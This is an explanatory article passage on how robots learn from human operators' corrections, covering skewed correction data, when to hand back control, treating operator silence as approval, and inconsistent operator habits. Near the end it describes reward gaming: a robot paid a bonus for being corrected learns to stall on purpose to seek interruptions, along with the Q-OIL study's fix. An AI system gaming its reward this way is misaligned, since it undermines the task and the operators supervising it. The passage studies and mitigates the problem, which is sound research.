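Corrections cover only the parts of a task where people step in, so they give an unbalanced picture of it. If operators usually take over after a mistake, much of the data shows how to recover from one. The robot may then learn to back off and try again when nothing is wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted these needless recoveries in successful runs with the PHIL robots and found roughly ten times as many after late corrections as after early ones. The success rate doesn't reflect this problem, because the robot still finishes the task.

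When the operator hands back control also affects the data. An operator who keeps control after the trouble is over adds recordings of things the robot could already do. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes software that returns control once the robot is back in a familiar situation. After two rounds of corrections, average success across seven tasks had risen by 49.1 percentage points, a better result than with manual switching.

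Periods without corrections can also mislead the software. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) treat the absence of an intervention as information about how well the robot is doing, which uses data that other methods discard. They report that a handful of interventions can be enough to learn from. They tested the method in simulation, on a real robot and with human participants. However, the absence of an intervention indicates approval only if the operator was watching and would have stepped in if they had objected to what the robot was doing.

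Suppose a robot cuts 100 corners too close. Its operator is also supervising three other robots, watches this one a quarter of the time, and corrects every bad corner they see, so they correct 25 and miss 75. Software that treats silence as approval would count three approvals for every correction. If the system also recorded which robot the operator was looking at, it could ignore the silence when they were watching another one. Even then, an operator who has stopped paying close attention, like many of the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, would leave many false approvals.

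An operator's habits get into the data along with their skill. In the *Q-OIL* study, people's corrections were on average worse than their full demonstrations of the task, and often favoured a different approach from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Either grasp can work, but a simple learner that averages them may send the gripper straight into the object, just as averaged steering commands sent a robot into a pillar.

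This problem is worse with machines that are harder to control. *ROVE* (2026) treats corrections to humanoid robots as mixed in quality because people find it difficult to control so many joints at once. It also cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at takeover made the hand jump, and the robot performed worse afterwards. PHIL reduces the risk of a jump by matching the operator's controller to the arm's current position at takeover, much as bumpless transfer does at handback.

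Rewarding a robot for following corrections can teach it to get into trouble, even though it seems a natural way to use imperfect help. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for getting through a gap, plus a bonus of 1 whenever the operator corrects it. It earns 10 if it drives straight through, but 11, minus any loss for the delay, if it stalls and the operator steers it through. Ordinary Q-learning passes the bonus back to the decision to stall, so the robot learns to seek interruptions.

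*Q-OIL* prevents this by keeping two sets of estimates. The first counts only the reward for the task, and the software uses it to value later steps. The second adds the bonus, but only to the movement the operator made. Stalling is then worth at most 10, and less if delay is penalized, while the bonus still favors the operator's way through the gap when the robot is already stuck. In simulation, success stayed stable across a fiftyfold range of bonuses with two sets of estimates, whereas with a single set it fell as the bonus grew.
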